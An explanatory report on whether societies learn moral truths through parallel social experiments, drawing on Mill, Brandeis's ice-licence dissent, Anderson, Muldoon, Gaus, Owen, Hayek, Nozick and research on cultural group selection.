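# Learning What Is Right by Trying It in Different Places: Distributed Social Experiments and Moral Change

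## What it means for societies to learn by trying different things at once

An experiment in living is an attempt by a person or group to live by an unusual rule or ideal, so that they and others can see how it turns out. When many communities do this side by side, each can learn from experiments it did not have to run itself. Few people doubt that communities can learn about roads or taxes this way, but whether they can also learn which ways of living are morally good is an open question in philosophy and the social sciences. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this question comes from two short texts, an 1859 chapter by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill and a 1932 opinion, in a case about the ice business, by Justice Louis Brandeis of the United States Supreme Court.

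### Mill and the pressure to conform

Mill made his proposal in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where he extended his argument for free speech from what people believe to how they live. He had already argued that people need to hear opposing opinions because they are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. Similarly, he thought that while people remain imperfect there should be "different experiments of living" (later writers mostly say "in living"), and that practice should show what each way of life is worth. Experimenters would act at their own risk, and their freedom would end where they injured others.

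Mill was reacting to a social climate more than to any law. He had grown up among the Philosophic Radicals, reformers around Jeremy Bentham who judged institutions by their effect on human happiness. After a breakdown in his twenties, he became more concerned with individual development and with what feeling and creativity add to happiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*. He had probably also faced disapproval himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* describes his two-decade friendship with Harriet Taylor, a married woman who later became his wife, as "somewhat scandalous".

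Mill described a Britain in which everyone, from the highest class to the lowest, lived under a "hostile and dreaded censorship" by their neighbours. People asked what others of their station usually did, until it no longer occurred to them to want anything else. Some of the penalties for being different were legal. Mill complained in a footnote that courts could declare people unfit to manage their own affairs, or set aside their wills, on evidence of little more than odd habits.

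Mill's first argument for tolerating experimenters was that people content with custom might learn something from them. He thought only a few people would ever try anything that improved on established practice, but he wanted to give unusual practices wide scope so that people could see in time which ones deserved to become customs. He also treated existing customs as evidence of what experience has taught other people, though that experience may have been narrow or misread, or may not suit someone in different circumstances.

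Most of the chapter concerns individuals, but near the end Mill turned to nations. He credited Europe's progress to its peoples and classes taking different paths. Each wanted to force the others onto its own path, but none succeeded for long, and each eventually accepted what the others had found. He contrasted Europe with China, which he claimed had stood still for thousands of years. His account of China is inaccurate, but his account of Europe extends his defence of eccentric individuals to whole communities.

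### A licence to sell ice

In 1925 Oklahoma declared the making and selling of ice a public business. New entrants needed a licence from a state commission, which could refuse one where existing plants already met local needs. The New State Ice Company held a licence and had invested $500,000 in its Oklahoma City business. When a man named Liebmann bought land there and started building an ice plant without applying for a licence, the company sued to stop him. Two lower courts sided with Liebmann, and in March 1932 the Supreme Court did too, by six votes to two, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*.

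Writing for the majority, Justice George Sutherland held that selling ice was an ordinary private business, like a grocer's or a baker's. In his view, the licence rule protected established sellers from competition rather than customers from monopoly, and so violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away liberty or property without due process of law. Calling the rule an experiment did not make it constitutional. Sutherland wrote that states may experiment, but may not give up essential liberties to do so.

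Brandeis dissented, and most of his opinion describes the ice trade in Oklahoma. The state was hot and had no natural ice to harvest, and few households owned a refrigerator. Only six or seven localities, with at most 235,000 of the state's roughly two million people, had any semblance of competition between ice sellers. The commission had regulated the trade for seventeen years before the 1925 law. Brandeis argued that legislators could reasonably believe, given these facts, that licences would help, and that judges should not substitute their own economic opinions for that belief.

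He then turned to the Depression. Some businessmen wanted to require a similar licence for new investment in any industry with too much capacity. Brandeis did not endorse the plan. He called the objections to it "obvious and grave" and wrote that nobody knew whether it was sound. He argued that nobody could know without trying it. Invention had advanced by trial and error, and a federation lets a society limit the harm from its errors, since "a single courageous State" can serve as a laboratory and try new things "without risk to the rest of the country". His view has since largely prevailed. The Court never overruled the decision, but according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, later rulings that recognise broad legislative authority have effectively superseded it.

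The promise about risk covers only the rest of the country, and Liebmann lived in Oklahoma. Mill's experimenters volunteer and bear the consequences themselves, whereas a state's experiment binds every resident, including those who object. By Mill's standard, Liebmann, with his unlicensed plant, looks more like the experimenter than Oklahoma does. Ice was also a favourable case for the promise, because Brandeis's evidence showed that it travelled badly. Each plant served a small area, so a bad ice law would hurt few people outside the state. By contrast, if a state loosened its rules on river pollution and the experiment failed, states downstream would bear some of the harm.

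### The process in five steps

Despite that difference, Mill and Brandeis both relied on a process that has five steps when one spells it out:

1. Communities adopt different rules or customs.
2. People live with the results for long enough that the effects appear.
3. The results become known elsewhere.
4. Other communities compare the results with one another and with their own.
5. Some practices spread, and others stay where they are or die out.

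Brandeis said a good deal about the first two steps and almost nothing about the rest. Mill had already considered how results become known. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he proposed that the state act as a "central depository" for the experience of many trials and circulate it, so that each experimenter could benefit from all the others. He applied the idea to schools, arguing that if the state ran any at all, they should be one experiment among many competing ones.

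A failure at any step stops the learning. Neighbouring peoples can keep different marriage customs for centuries, live with the consequences and learn nothing from each other, because nobody compares the results or because each side regards the other as barbarous.

The most obvious advantage of trying options in parallel, rather than in turn, is speed. If five options each need ten years to show their effects, one society needs fifty years to try them all, but five communities trying one each need only ten. Parallel trials also limit the harm from failures. If a single society tries a ruinous option, everybody lives under it, but if one of five equally sized communities tries it, only a fifth of the people do.

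The remaining gain is that communities without the new rule can serve as comparison communities for judging its effects. In the case of the ice law, Brandeis reported that service in Oklahoma had improved materially after 1925. But much else was changing. According to figures in his footnotes, the average price of an electric household refrigerator fell from $425 in 1925 to $245 in 1931, and yearly ice consumption per person rose from 712 pounds in 1919 to 1,157 in 1929. Nobody who looked at Oklahoma alone could tell how much of the improvement came from the licences. Kansas, where legislators had introduced a similar bill, went through much the same changes in technology. If its ice service improved just as much without a law, the licences probably did little. This inference depends on how similar the two states were, and communities that choose different rules usually differ in other ways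 as well.

When a society tries options in turn, each trial can draw on the lessons of the last, and the same people can compare two arrangements from memory. Parallel trials lose some of these advantages, but they are faster and allow a better comparison.

### Three things a trial could teach

So far "results" has meant several different things, and one example can show the difference between them. Suppose one of several neighbouring provinces lets married women keep their own wages and property, while in the others a wife's earnings belong to her husband.

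Observers could first learn what the rule *causes*. They could measure how many wives take paid work, how much families save, how often couples separate and how long children stay at school. These are ordinary questions of social science, though they are difficult to answer in practice.

They could also learn what the rule is worth to those who live with it. They can't learn this from the counts alone, because a wife may value having her own money, and her husband may resent it, even if the change leaves the family no richer and him no poorer. People can learn some of this only by living under the rule, since a woman who has never controlled money may not know beforehand what it would mean to her. Outsiders then have to rely on what the participants report, which will leave out the wives' views if no one lets them speak.

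Finally, people might learn that they should revise a *moral principle*, here the principle that a wife owes her husband obedience. If people hold it because they think women cannot manage property, or that a household falls apart without a single head, the province's experience counts directly against those beliefs. But someone who holds it as a divine command can accept all the figures and testimony and still keep the principle.

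In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill claimed in one sentence that the legal subordination of women was wrong in itself and that it was one of the chief hindrances to human improvement. A trial can clearly test whether subordination hinders improvement. The hardest question in the subject is whether any trial can test the claim that it is wrong in itself. A person can be confident that societies learn what effects rules have while doubting that they learn anything about right and wrong.

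### Learning, and change that only looks like it

Moral opinion changes all the time, often without anyone learning anything. In this report, moral learning means a lasting improvement in moral judgment that comes from evidence, experience or argument. A population that drops a cruel custom because a conqueror forbids it has improved its conduct but has not necessarily learned anything.

Individual lives show how hard it is to tell learning from following the opinion of others. John Newton traded in slaves and, though deeply religious, had no scruples about it. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Given that timing, the abolitionists may have brought him to see what he had long had the evidence to see, which would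 be learning, or he may just have followed the opinion around him.

The same doubt arises when whole communities come to agree on a practice. One test is whether the practice would have spread just as far if its results had been bad. If so, the agreement is no evidence that the practice is good. Three common causes of agreement tend to spread practices whatever their results.

Force is the clearest example of how a custom can spread without being tested against alternatives. Mill granted that a nearly universal custom would have some evidence in its favour if people had adopted it after trying and comparing the alternatives. But he argued that men's rule over women began with men's superior strength, and that no society had ever tried anything else. If he was right, the custom's universality made it harder to evaluate, because there was no society without it to use as a comparison.

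Fashion can produce agreement without compelling anyone. Mill noticed that his contemporaries tolerated change "provided all change together". He argued that the same idea of beauty or convenience would not occur to everyone at one moment and lose its appeal for everyone at another, so when everyone changes at once, they are probably not responding to reasons.

The influence of wealth is harder to judge. People imitate those better off than themselves, as Mill also complained, and a rich community can advertise its customs or pay others to adopt them. If the customs helped make the community rich, we can learn something about prosperity from their spread, though not about whether the way of life is good or just. We can learn hardly anything from it if the wealth came from coal or a good harbour.

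The ice law shows that a law can spread without states necessarily learning from one another. Oklahoma was apparently the first state to pass such a law. Arkansas followed in 1929, and by the time of the case legislators had introduced bills in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas. Those states might have been learning from Oklahoma's experiment, or they might have been responding to the ice companies. Brandeis documented the companies' unremitting efforts to protect their markets from competition, and a licence that kept newcomers out benefited them even if it didn't benefit their customers.

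### Where the main views part

On one view, close to Mill's, living by a rule tests it, and people who take part in the test, or watch it with an open mind, can come away with better moral principles. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) defends a version of this view, and the philosopher Ryan Muldoon has offered another reading of Mill's experiments. A second view relies less on anyone's judgment. It holds that communities whose customs serve them well survive, grow, attract members and are imitated, so competition between communities selects customs even if nobody understands why the successful ones work. Sceptics of both views argue that local variation teaches little, because the results are ambiguous and communities copy each other for bad reasons, and that it does too much harm, because people have to live under the bad rules while others wait to learn from the results.

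Much of this dispute is about whether people can recognize the results of a moral experiment when they may disagree about what counts as a good result. Those who think living by a rule tests it must assume they can. Those who rely on competition don't need that assumption, but they have to explain why the customs that win would be good and not just good at winning. Both views require communities to adopt what works more often than what is fashionable or backed by power. It is also unclear whether slow, local spread gives people time to test each option before everyone settles on one, or only prolongs the harm from bad rules. The answer affects what would be lost if advanced AI made social change much faster, and whether simulated societies could make up for that loss.

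## The view that living by a rule is a test of it

John Stuart Mill's life is the best-known case of testing a moral view by living under it. His father, James Mill, was a close ally of Bentham and educated him to serve the happiness of mankind. At twenty, Mill found that he no longer cared about that goal. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treated the episode as a test of Bentham's *conception of the good*, meaning his view about what makes a life worth living, and concluded that Bentham's view failed.

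Bentham held that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. Mill came to think that some pleasures are better in kind. He proposed an empirical test of which ones are better, based on what people decidedly prefer when they have known both. Cordasco (2023), in *The Ethics of Entrepreneurship*, quotes Anderson's argument that this test let Mill find a place for ethical ideals while remaining an empiricist.

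### Five good years and a collapse

Mill first read Bentham in the winter of 1821, when he was fifteen, and made reforming the world his aim in life. He recounts in his *Autobiography* that he congratulated himself on having placed his happiness in something he could always make progress on and never finish. This satisfied him for several years. Then, in the autumn of 1826, while in "a dull state of nerves", he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. Since the goal had lost its appeal, he couldn't see how he would ever care about the means again.

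Mill went on working out of habit and gave speeches at his debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing of that year's debates. He doubted he could bear to go on like this for more than a year. Within six months he came across a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and was relieved that he could still feel something. He slowly began to enjoy ordinary things again, though he had relapses that sometimes lasted months.

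In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth's shorter poems. He had feared that life would stop being enjoyable once reformers succeeded and people had nothing left to struggle against. The poems gave him a pleasure in quiet contemplation that did not depend on struggle. By the end of this period he had come to think that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, and that they need to cultivate their feelings as well as their powers of analysis.

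Anderson draws a two-part test from this story. A conception of the good has to move the person who holds it, and it has to help that person resolve a crisis and understand why it came and why it ended. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes how personal this makes the experiment. James Mill ran it, but his son was the one who could refute the view it tested, because he had the crisis and found no remedy in Bentham.

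Mill's contented years are a problem for judging a way of life by what people report. An observer who questioned him in 1825 would have recorded a success. People adapt even to bad conditions and then say they are content, and Mill believed that teachers could bring this about deliberately. According to the psychology he had learned, people love or hate things because education or experience has attached pleasant or painful ideas to them. Teachers who began early and kept up the praise and blame could therefore create lifelong desires that had no natural connection with their objects.

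Anderson's test is harder to pass than a satisfaction survey, because people must also be able to make sense of their lives in terms of the conception. Mill's trained contentment fell apart when he examined it, but he thought that the habit of analysis, if nothing balanced it, wore away good feelings too. He called it "a perpetual worm at the root both of the passions and of the virtues", and he believed that people who ask themselves whether they are happy cease to be so. If he was right, a sound way of life can fail under scrutiny. An unsound one can also survive if the training was intense enough and came before the habit of analysis. Longer trials help somewhat, since a trial of Mill's upbringing that ended in 1825 would have missed the collapse.

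### The argument and its weakest premise

Anderson's case against the view Mill grew up with runs roughly as follows:

1. On that view, someone who makes the good of mankind the object of life has the surest source of happiness.
2. Mill sincerely adopted this object and lived by it for about five years.
3. He then found that even complete success would not make him happy, and nothing in the view restored his desire for it.
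4. The view cannot explain why he collapsed or why he recovered.
5. A different view, on which people must cultivate their feelings and some pleasures rank above others, both moved him and explained what had happened to him.
6. If one conception of the good fails to move a person and cannot explain that person's crisis, and another does both, the person has reason to adopt the other.
7. So Mill had reason to give up the conception he was raised on.

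Anyone who thinks that facts cannot test values will reject premise 6. Mill's misery is evidence about what is good only if one already assumes that misery counts against a way of life. A monk who believed that suffering brought him closer to God could have been as miserable as Mill was that winter and kept his creed.

The monk can dismiss a miserable result as irrelevant, but Bentham's followers could hardly do so, because they believed that all value lies in how life feels. Many other moral views include some prediction that experience can test, for instance that honest people sleep well.

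The American philosopher John Dewey had a more general answer. He was a pragmatist, and pragmatists judge ideas by what happens when people act on them. Wilson Quarterly (2007) quotes him calling it astonishing and depressing that people had spent so much energy fighting for the truth of their creeds, compared with what they had spent on "putting them to the test of acting upon them". For Dewey, people who judge something good are partly predicting that they will still value it after living with the consequences. They need some standard for judging those consequences, but later experience may lead them to revise that standard too.

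Scientists face a version of the same difficulty. In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) retells an example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. After about 1630, most physical scientists assumed that the universe consisted of tiny particles in motion, and their models had no place for an "occult quality" such as gravity. They were judging results by a flawed theory, yet physicists eventually revised it. The comparison gives Dewey only limited support, because physicists who disagreed about gravity could still agree on where a planet was.

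Premise 4 is weaker, because Mill's training did supply an explanation of his collapse. He thought his teachers had used praise and blame to attach him to the good of mankind, and had then taught him to analyse everything, which dissolved the attachment. That explanation uses the psychology he had learned from them. A loyal Benthamite could conclude that James Mill had chosen the right goal and taught it badly. Mill wrote that he never wavered in his belief that happiness is the test of all rules of conduct. He had changed his mind about how people become happy, and later did so about which pleasures matter most, but he kept that standard.

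The crisis may also have had other causes. Mill described his initial mood as one that "everybody is occasionally liable to". An essay on Mill published by Brookings emphasises his belief that circumstances fix people's characters, which he said weighed on him "like an incubus" in later bouts of dejection. To the extent that this belief made him miserable, the episode is evidence about determinism and has little to do with what is good. Wordsworth's poems cannot explain how the recovery began, because Mill was already recovering more than a year before he read them. Nearly all the evidence comes from Mill, who wrote his account decades later, when he had long held the views he said he had learned from the crisis.

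Anderson's argument is stronger if premise 4 is only about the remedy. The theory Mill had learned could describe how his feelings wore away, but it left him believing that no power in nature could give him new ones, and poetry then did. A view on which cultivating the feelings is part of living well can explain why he needed poetry and what he should do next. This is an advantage over the view he was raised on, though Bentham's followers could have adopted the same advice without giving up much of their theory.

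Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only one man. A single case can refute a claim about everybody, such as the claim that devotion to mankind will satisfy anyone who truly adopts it, but it can't show that Mill's new outlook would suit anybody else. Mill was tempted to think it could, and felt during the crisis that the flaw in his life "must be a flaw in life itself". Later he recommended his new theory of happiness only to people with a moderate capacity for enjoyment, although he thought this meant most people. Different poets suited Mill and his friend Roebuck. Mill persuaded Roebuck to read Wordsworth, and Roebuck seemed to admire the poems at first, but he had a taste for action and struggle and preferred Byron, who had done Mill no good.

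### From single lives to shared rules

Ryan Muldoon's version of the view relies on experiments by many different people. Mill's upbringing tested a conception of the good. In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) argues that larger experiments can also explore conceptions of the *right*, meaning the rules by which people with different ideas of the good live together. For example, someone who gives up meat and likes her life better has learned something about her own good, while vegetarians and meat-eaters who must share one kitchen in a boarding house are trying out a rule for living together.

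Muldoon argued against *public reason*, the view that political rules are justified when they rest on reasons all reasonable citizens can share. John Rawls developed the most influential version of this view. Muldoon shares Mill's worry that people often agree only because they feel pressure to fit in. He would instead justify a political culture by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. A group tries a new arrangement, and by living with it, people with different values discover their reasons to keep or change it. Other groups then adopt what they find useful, and the process starts again when conditions change. Justification becomes part of "iterated discovery", in words that Schliesser quotes, with perspectives in permanent competition. Muldoon's later book, *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, develops this into a model in which groups with different perspectives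 bargain over the rules and keep revising them.

A surprising consequence of this view is that a society's rules are better supported when fewer people share the same conception of the good. Suppose a village of devout Calvinists forbids trading on Sundays. Their satisfaction with the ban is weak evidence that it would suit anybody else. If Calvinists, Muslims and atheists have lived together under several arrangements and all prefer to keep a weekly day without trade, the evidence is much better, because it doesn't depend on any one creed.

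Muldoon's argument isn't biased towards novelty, since people may discover from experiments why an old arrangement has worked so well. He also warns against forgetting abandoned perspectives, which may become useful again in different circumstances. But a rule can also last because people would lose too much by leaving it. If a tenant would lose her home by moving to another village, her staying is hardly evidence that she likes her own village's customs.

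Where people can leave, another problem is that those who join and stay differ from everyone else. Suppose 200 enthusiasts found a village with common property, and after ten years 120 have left. Nearly all of the remaining 80 say that their lives are better than before. A visitor who talks only to them will hear that the village is a success, although more than half the founders have given up on it. The founders were also keener on common property than most people. A nearby town can therefore learn little from the remaining villagers about how its own residents would take to the system.

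Muldoon's process can reduce this problem if the practice spreads gradually to less enthusiastic groups. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work describes him as optimistic that successful innovations will spread beyond the communities that first tried them. Cordasco makes a similar point about businesses. Entrepreneurs set up firms that differ in how much say employees have and how freely they can work from home, so people who would never found such a firm can try working in one. Some self-selection remains because they still choose where to apply, but each new group tests the practice more fairly than the founders did.

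Mill's childhood was free of self-selection, because nobody asked him whether he wanted to take part. But that made adaptation more of a worry, since he absorbed the experiment's values before he was old enough to question them. Using volunteers reduces that worry but introduces self-selection, and it is hard to design a trial that avoids both problems.

### Searching better and agreeing less

Differences among the people running trials also affect what they think of trying. Gaus argues that people can help one another find better moral options because they sort the world into different categories. Most people search by making small changes to something they already know, and which changes seem small depends on which options they regard as similar. A reformer who thinks of punishment as time in prison will try longer or shorter sentences, while one who thinks of it as making amends to the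 victim might try repayment first.

Gaus gives an abstract example with two teams and five options, T1 to T5. The first team sees the options in the order T1, T2, T3, T4, T5. It moves from T1 to T2 and finds an improvement, but T3 turns out much worse and T4 worse still, so the team settles for T2. The second team sees the order as T1, T2, T5, T4, T3. T5 is only a small step from T2 in this order, so the team tries it and finds a great improvement. The first team can now adopt T5, which it would never have reached on its own.

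People can also gain from having different ways of predicting what a rule will do. Gaus takes this point from the social scientist Scott Page, whose Diversity Prediction Theorem concerns what happens when people average their predictions:

error of the average prediction = average individual error − variance of the predictions

Suppose a reform will cut reoffending by 18 per cent, and one model predicts a cut of 10 per cent and another a cut of 30 per cent. Their squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. The mean of the two predictions is 20 per cent, so its squared error is only 4. The difference always equals the variance of the predictions, which here is 100, so the mean prediction has a smaller squared error than the models do on average, unless they all agree. It need not beat the best model, though, and a forecaster who predicted 19 per cent would have done better than the mean.

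The theorem assumes a true number that everyone will accept once the results are in. The example of the five options similarly assumes that both teams will think highly of T5 when they see it. In Page and Lu Hong's mathematical models, searchers who differ only in which options they consider similar always agree on what each option is worth. Gaus thinks this assumption is too strong for most moral questions, because people who categorise things differently often evaluate them differently too. In the dispute over abortion, for instance, one side believes that embryos have souls and the other does not. Gaus thinks the two sides would disagree even if they shared every standard of value.

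He also calculates how much such disagreement is possible. He divides a moral perspective into six parts, including its standards of value, its categories and its predictions. If there were ten reasonable positions on each part, and every combination were reasonable, there would be a million reasonable perspectives. Even if everyone agreed on standards of value, 100,000 would remain.

Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, found that this creates a dilemma for anyone searching for a perfectly just society. People who all see things the same way search badly and can't find their ideal, but a group varied enough to search well ends up disagreeing about what the ideal is. Gaus's answer was an "open society", which people with many different perspectives could accept for their own reasons without agreeing on what it should aim for. In parallel experiments, one community might therefore find T5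 and celebrate it while its neighbour considers the same results a disaster. Communities will then learn most from others who share some of their values but look for solutions in different places.

The political philosopher David Wiens doubts the search model. In *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017), he criticises the habit of picturing justice as high ground in a mountainous landscape, and defends a simpler model in which people estimate how just each available option would be and choose the best. Gaus replies that people seldom know what all their options are, let alone how just each would be. Gaus seems right about large changes such as new forms of property or family, where people discover some of the options only after somebody has tried them. Wiens's model may work well enough when a legislature chooses between three known versions of a tax.

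### Who gets to interpret the trial

If people disagree about values, the experimenters may judge the trial by the values they are supposed to be testing. A commune devoted to obedience will count its obedient children as a success. Mill said that a person with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience is the best judge of how to live his own life. But Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, points out that people who disagree about whether a pursuit is worthwhile will very likely disagree about who has enough common sense and experience. The same problem affects Mill's ranking of pleasures, which depends on the preferences of people with the right experience.

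Swan, writing about toleration, thought that Mill's complaints about unquestioned custom applied equally to unquestioned novelty. On that view, outsiders should criticise experiments. But their criticism can distort the result. In one of Swan's examples, John has taken up an unpopular practice in a small town. A neighbour's honest arguments against it don't convince him, but he can't bear confrontation, so he changes how he behaves in public. Anyone counting how many people still followed the practice would take John's change as evidence against it.

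Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes avoiding the circularity by evaluating the process of change instead of its outcome. She argues that if people changed their norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to believe the new norms are better, without having to assume our preferred answer. She names two methods of discovery: experiments in living and the reduction of bias.

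This helps because people who disagree about outcomes often agree about procedure. A defender and an opponent of husbands' authority might both accept that a judge should hear both sides of a quarrel. But they may still disagree about what counts as bias. A man who thinks women are too emotional to assess a marriage law will think that leaving them out *reduces* bias. Anderson needs an argument against him that doesn't rely on the equality he denies. The best one may be that he can't know what the law does to wives if he never asks them.

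Anderson (2015), in *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, traces much moral bias to power and argues that the powerful are unlikely to correct it by reflecting on their own. She therefore requires that everyone affected by a trial be able to help design it and interpret its results. She had illustrated this condition with freed people's disputes over the terms of their labour after slavery. The condition has roots in early pragmatism. The historian James Kloppenberg argues that the kind of truth-testing William James and Dewey had in mind requires democratic forms of cultural experimentation. Giving everyone a voice makes it harder for those in charge to declare success by themselves, but it doesn't correct for adaptation, since people who have fully adjusted to a bad arrangement may defend it.

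Robert Owen's cotton-mill village at New Lanark, in Scotland, was a social experiment without this condition. Owen was a self-made capitalist who thought that manufacturers focused too much on improving their machines and too little on improving their workers. He housed his workers better, delayed child labour so that children could go to school, and gave adults time to attend public lectures. Schliesser writes that the village was, by all accounts, immensely profitable. This was good evidence that an employer could treat workers better than was usual and still make a great deal of money.

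In *A New View of Society*, published between 1813 and 1816, Owen claimed that more than twenty years of "multiplied experiments" had proved his principles, which he called "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". He considered the principles more important than the details of how he had applied them. His father-in-law, David Dale, had run the mills before him, but Owen dismissed that as a "very partial" experiment, apparently because Dale had not controlled the whole environment and had left much of the supervision to others.

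Owen's total control made the results harder to interpret. He changed housing, schooling and discipline together, so nobody could tell which had made the difference, and Schliesser notes that Owen did not share his methods or data. In practice, his universal principles were also a plan for managing the working class, whose members he did not expect to rise much in society. Above all, Owen himself defined success, as an orderly and productive workforce that committed fewer crimes and treated others more generously. The village school taught children his principles from a very early age, so by the time they were old enough to judge the experiment, they had learned to do so by his standards. Schliesser compares this to the drilling Mill received from his father.

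Owen later proposed that the government apply his principles to the whole nation from above, and Schliesser suggests reading *On Liberty* as an attack on the spirit of that proposal. Owen may have come to share some of these doubts. He spent much of the rest of his life organising small communities from the bottom up, most famously New Harmony, in Indiana. Its members had chosen to join, so they were less likely than the children of New Lanark to approve of the arrangements merely because he had trained them to, but they were also less representative of the general population.

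## The view that competition between communities does the selecting

Owen decided for himself what would count as success at New Lanark, which made his trial hard for others to learn from. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, thought that groups with better customs would outgrow the rest, so communities could arrive at better customs without anyone judging a trial or even knowing that one was under way.

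### Customs that carry knowledge

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that nobody knows more than a fraction of the facts on which their plans depend, so people rely on habits and institutions that earlier generations arrived at by trial and error. For example, a farmer might leave each field idle every third year because he believes that a spirit in the soil needs the rest. His custom preserves something useful that earlier farmers found, though he can't say what it is. A planner who asked him to justify it would hear only about the spirit, and might well order him to plant the field.

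Hayek thought that moral rules could carry knowledge in the same way, as long as people enforced them by disapproval and not by law. A person with a strong enough reason can then break a custom and accept the disapproval. When neighboring groups keep slightly different rules, the more effective rules may displace the others. Mill would have agreed with much of this, though he saw the pressure to conform as the main threat to experiments, while Hayek thought a free society depended on most people following its conventions most of the time without asking for reasons.

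Competition between groups plays a much larger part in Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), where he wrote that "cultural evolution operates largely through group selection". The title refers to the belief that people can design a social order to suit themselves. Hayek's main examples of undesigned rules were private property, honesty, contract and trade with strangers. These rules went against feelings people had inherited from life in small bands, and hardly anyone understood their benefits. But groups that kept the rules could feed more people, and over time they displaced or absorbed groups that didn't. Hayek was not a believer, but he thought religion had helped, because supernatural beliefs kept groups loyal to a practice long enough for selection to work.

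Hayek was less clear about how the better rules reach other groups. Sometimes he meant through population growth, as when he argued that capitalism had created the working class by keeping alive people who would otherwise have died. But a rule that outsiders can copy can spread even if the group that invented it never grows. He also never settled whether outsiders adopt the better rules freely or only after losing a war.

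### A filter made of people leaving

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a competition between communities in which conquest is forbidden. He began with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, with any inhabitants, but each of them can also imagine a world and leave for it. If you made yourself king and everyone else your servant, they would leave. A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that would last if everyone in it were equally free to leave.

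Real people can't create worlds, but they can found communities, recruit members and move between them. Nozick therefore proposed a framework in which anyone may start a community on any voluntary terms and nobody may impose their ideal on others. A community could abolish private property or require daily prayer. A minimal state would protect people against force, theft and fraud, and otherwise leave the communities alone.

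Nozick contrasted two ways of looking for a good society. With a *design device*, people work out a description of the best society and then build it. With a *filter device*, they start from many candidates and discard the bad ones. He thought people were too complicated, and knew too little about themselves, for design to work alone. Filtering requires less knowledge, because people can notice that something is wrong with a community without being able to describe a perfect one. They try living in a community, then change it or leave if they are dissatisfied. Some communities die out or split, while others flourish and are imitated. Since founders learn from the surviving communities, the next set of candidates may be better.

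Nozick did not expect this process to produce a single winner. He doubted that one kind of life could be best for everyone, because people differ too much, and he illustrated this with a long list of names that included Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. Even one person can't have every good at once. A town where everyone knows everyone, for example, can't also offer the anonymity of a big city. Everyone would live under one pattern only if everyone chose it. In Hayek's account, successful groups grow large, but a monastery with forty contented monks can pass Nozick's filter as easily as a city of a million.

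### Three routes to other groups

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have spent decades building mathematical models of how a group's customs spread to other groups, a question Hayek left open. They call the process *cultural group selection*. It happens when groups with a custom are more likely than groups without it to survive, grow, attract members or be imitated.

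Most biologists doubt that selection between groups has done much to shape genes, because migrants mix the groups and selfish individuals tend to do better than generous ones inside each group. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) argued that selection between groups can shape customs more easily. Newcomers usually take up the majority's ways, and groups punish people who break the rules, so two groups can stay different even when many people move between them. A defeated group can also break up, with most of its members surviving and joining the winners. They bring their genes with them but give up many of their customs.

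Their clearest case of conquest concerns the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The Nuer's customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, led them to maintain larger tribes than the Dinka did, so they could field more fighters. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka land and absorbed many of the Dinka.

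Migration can work within a lifetime, since a family only has to hear of a better place and be able to go there. The custom spreads if newcomers adopt the local rules rather than replace them with their own. But people often can't move. Balinese rice farmers got better harvests where they synchronised their planting, yet *Re-examining Balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* reports little evidence that farmers moved to the better-organised areas, perhaps because the pattern of property rights limited their chances of getting new land.

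Imitation may be the fastest route, because no group has to die and nobody has to move. Suppose each village has settled on one of two ways of sharing water, and either works only if most people follow it. A villager who alone copies the better system from a neighboring village gains nothing, but if enough villagers copy it together, the whole village switches and can then influence the next one. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) found that under plausible conditions, imitation across groups spreads good norms quickly and norms from different places can combine.

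Copying can still take decades, because outsiders seldom see how a whole set of rules works together and can't easily try out part of it. German dye firms dominated the world market by 1900 with the help of the first industrial research laboratories, but British and American firms and governments didn't start copying German research institutions on a large scale until after the Second World War.

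*Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 critical review, points out that conquest and faster growth act on whole groups, whereas individuals decide whether to copy or migrate. Hayek's account, in which nobody has to judge, therefore fits conquest and growth best. People who copy a neighbouring community or move there don't need to understand why its customs work, but they do have to see that it is better off.

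### Group extinction in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) tried to measure how fast selection works when groups die out. They used anthropologists' accounts of warfare in precolonial New Guinea, and for five peoples they could calculate what share of local groups disappeared in each 25-year generation. They then asked how quickly a custom that helped groups survive would spread if groups disappeared at those rates.

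The rates ran from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin gives a median of 16.7 per cent and a figure of 18 per cent for the Mae Enga, one of the strongest cases. Typically a clan lost a war with a neighbour and its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. New groups formed when existing groups, usually large and successful ones, split. The mechanism depends on new groups forming this way, because a group that splits off takes its parent's customs with it, while a group of migrants from many places would start with a mixture.

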